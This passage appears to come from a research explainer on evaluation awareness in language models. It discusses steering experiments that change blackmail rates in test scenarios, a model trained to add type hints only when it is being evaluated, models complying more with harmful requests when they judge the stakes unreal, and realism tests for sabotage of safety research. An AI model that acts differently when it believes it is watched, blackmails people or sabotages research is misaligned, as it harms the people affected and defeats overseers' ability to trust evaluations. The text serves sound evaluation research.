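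So an increase in blackmail after steering against test awareness is not enough to show that the loss of awareness caused it. But the bookshelf result doesn't show that awareness is irrelevant either. The bookshelf vector changed both how often GLM-5 mentioned a test and how often it attempted blackmail, so it may happen to overlap with the direction that carries test awareness, or it may have changed the two behaviours separately. Steering left performance on mathematics and tool-use tests broadly intact, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation.

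This problem applies less directly to the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which removed directions rather than adding them. The GLM-5 results still suggest that both kinds of intervention need many controls, since a single unrelated vector can have a large effect by chance.

### Models whose untested behaviour is known

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would act if it were certain the blackmail scenario was real, so there is no correct rate to compare with the 7%. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. The model learned to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluation. Adding a steering vector made it write code during evaluation as it would in deployment.

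This shows that steering can recover a model's deployed behaviour when that behaviour is known. But the training created the link between recognising a test and adding type hints, so the result doesn't show that production models have such a link. Adding type hints is also much simpler than deciding whether to blackmail someone.

Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests when it infers that nothing real is at stake. Suppressing its awareness of the test could then make it look safer, so researchers cannot assume that the suppression failed whenever the model looks safer.

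Changing the prompt can also reduce a model's awareness of being tested, without putting the model into artificial internal states. Gurnee and colleagues measured this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically clear on eight. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Most of those models almost never mentioned being tested, so counting such mentions would miss any awareness they had.

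UK AISI has also worked on making its tests more realistic, including a test of whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. A more realistic prompt can still change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its awareness of being tested, for example by making the stakes clearer. Researchers therefore need to measure both the internal signal of that awareness and the behaviour on the same pairs of prompts, and check whether the behaviour changes most on the pairs where the signal changes most.
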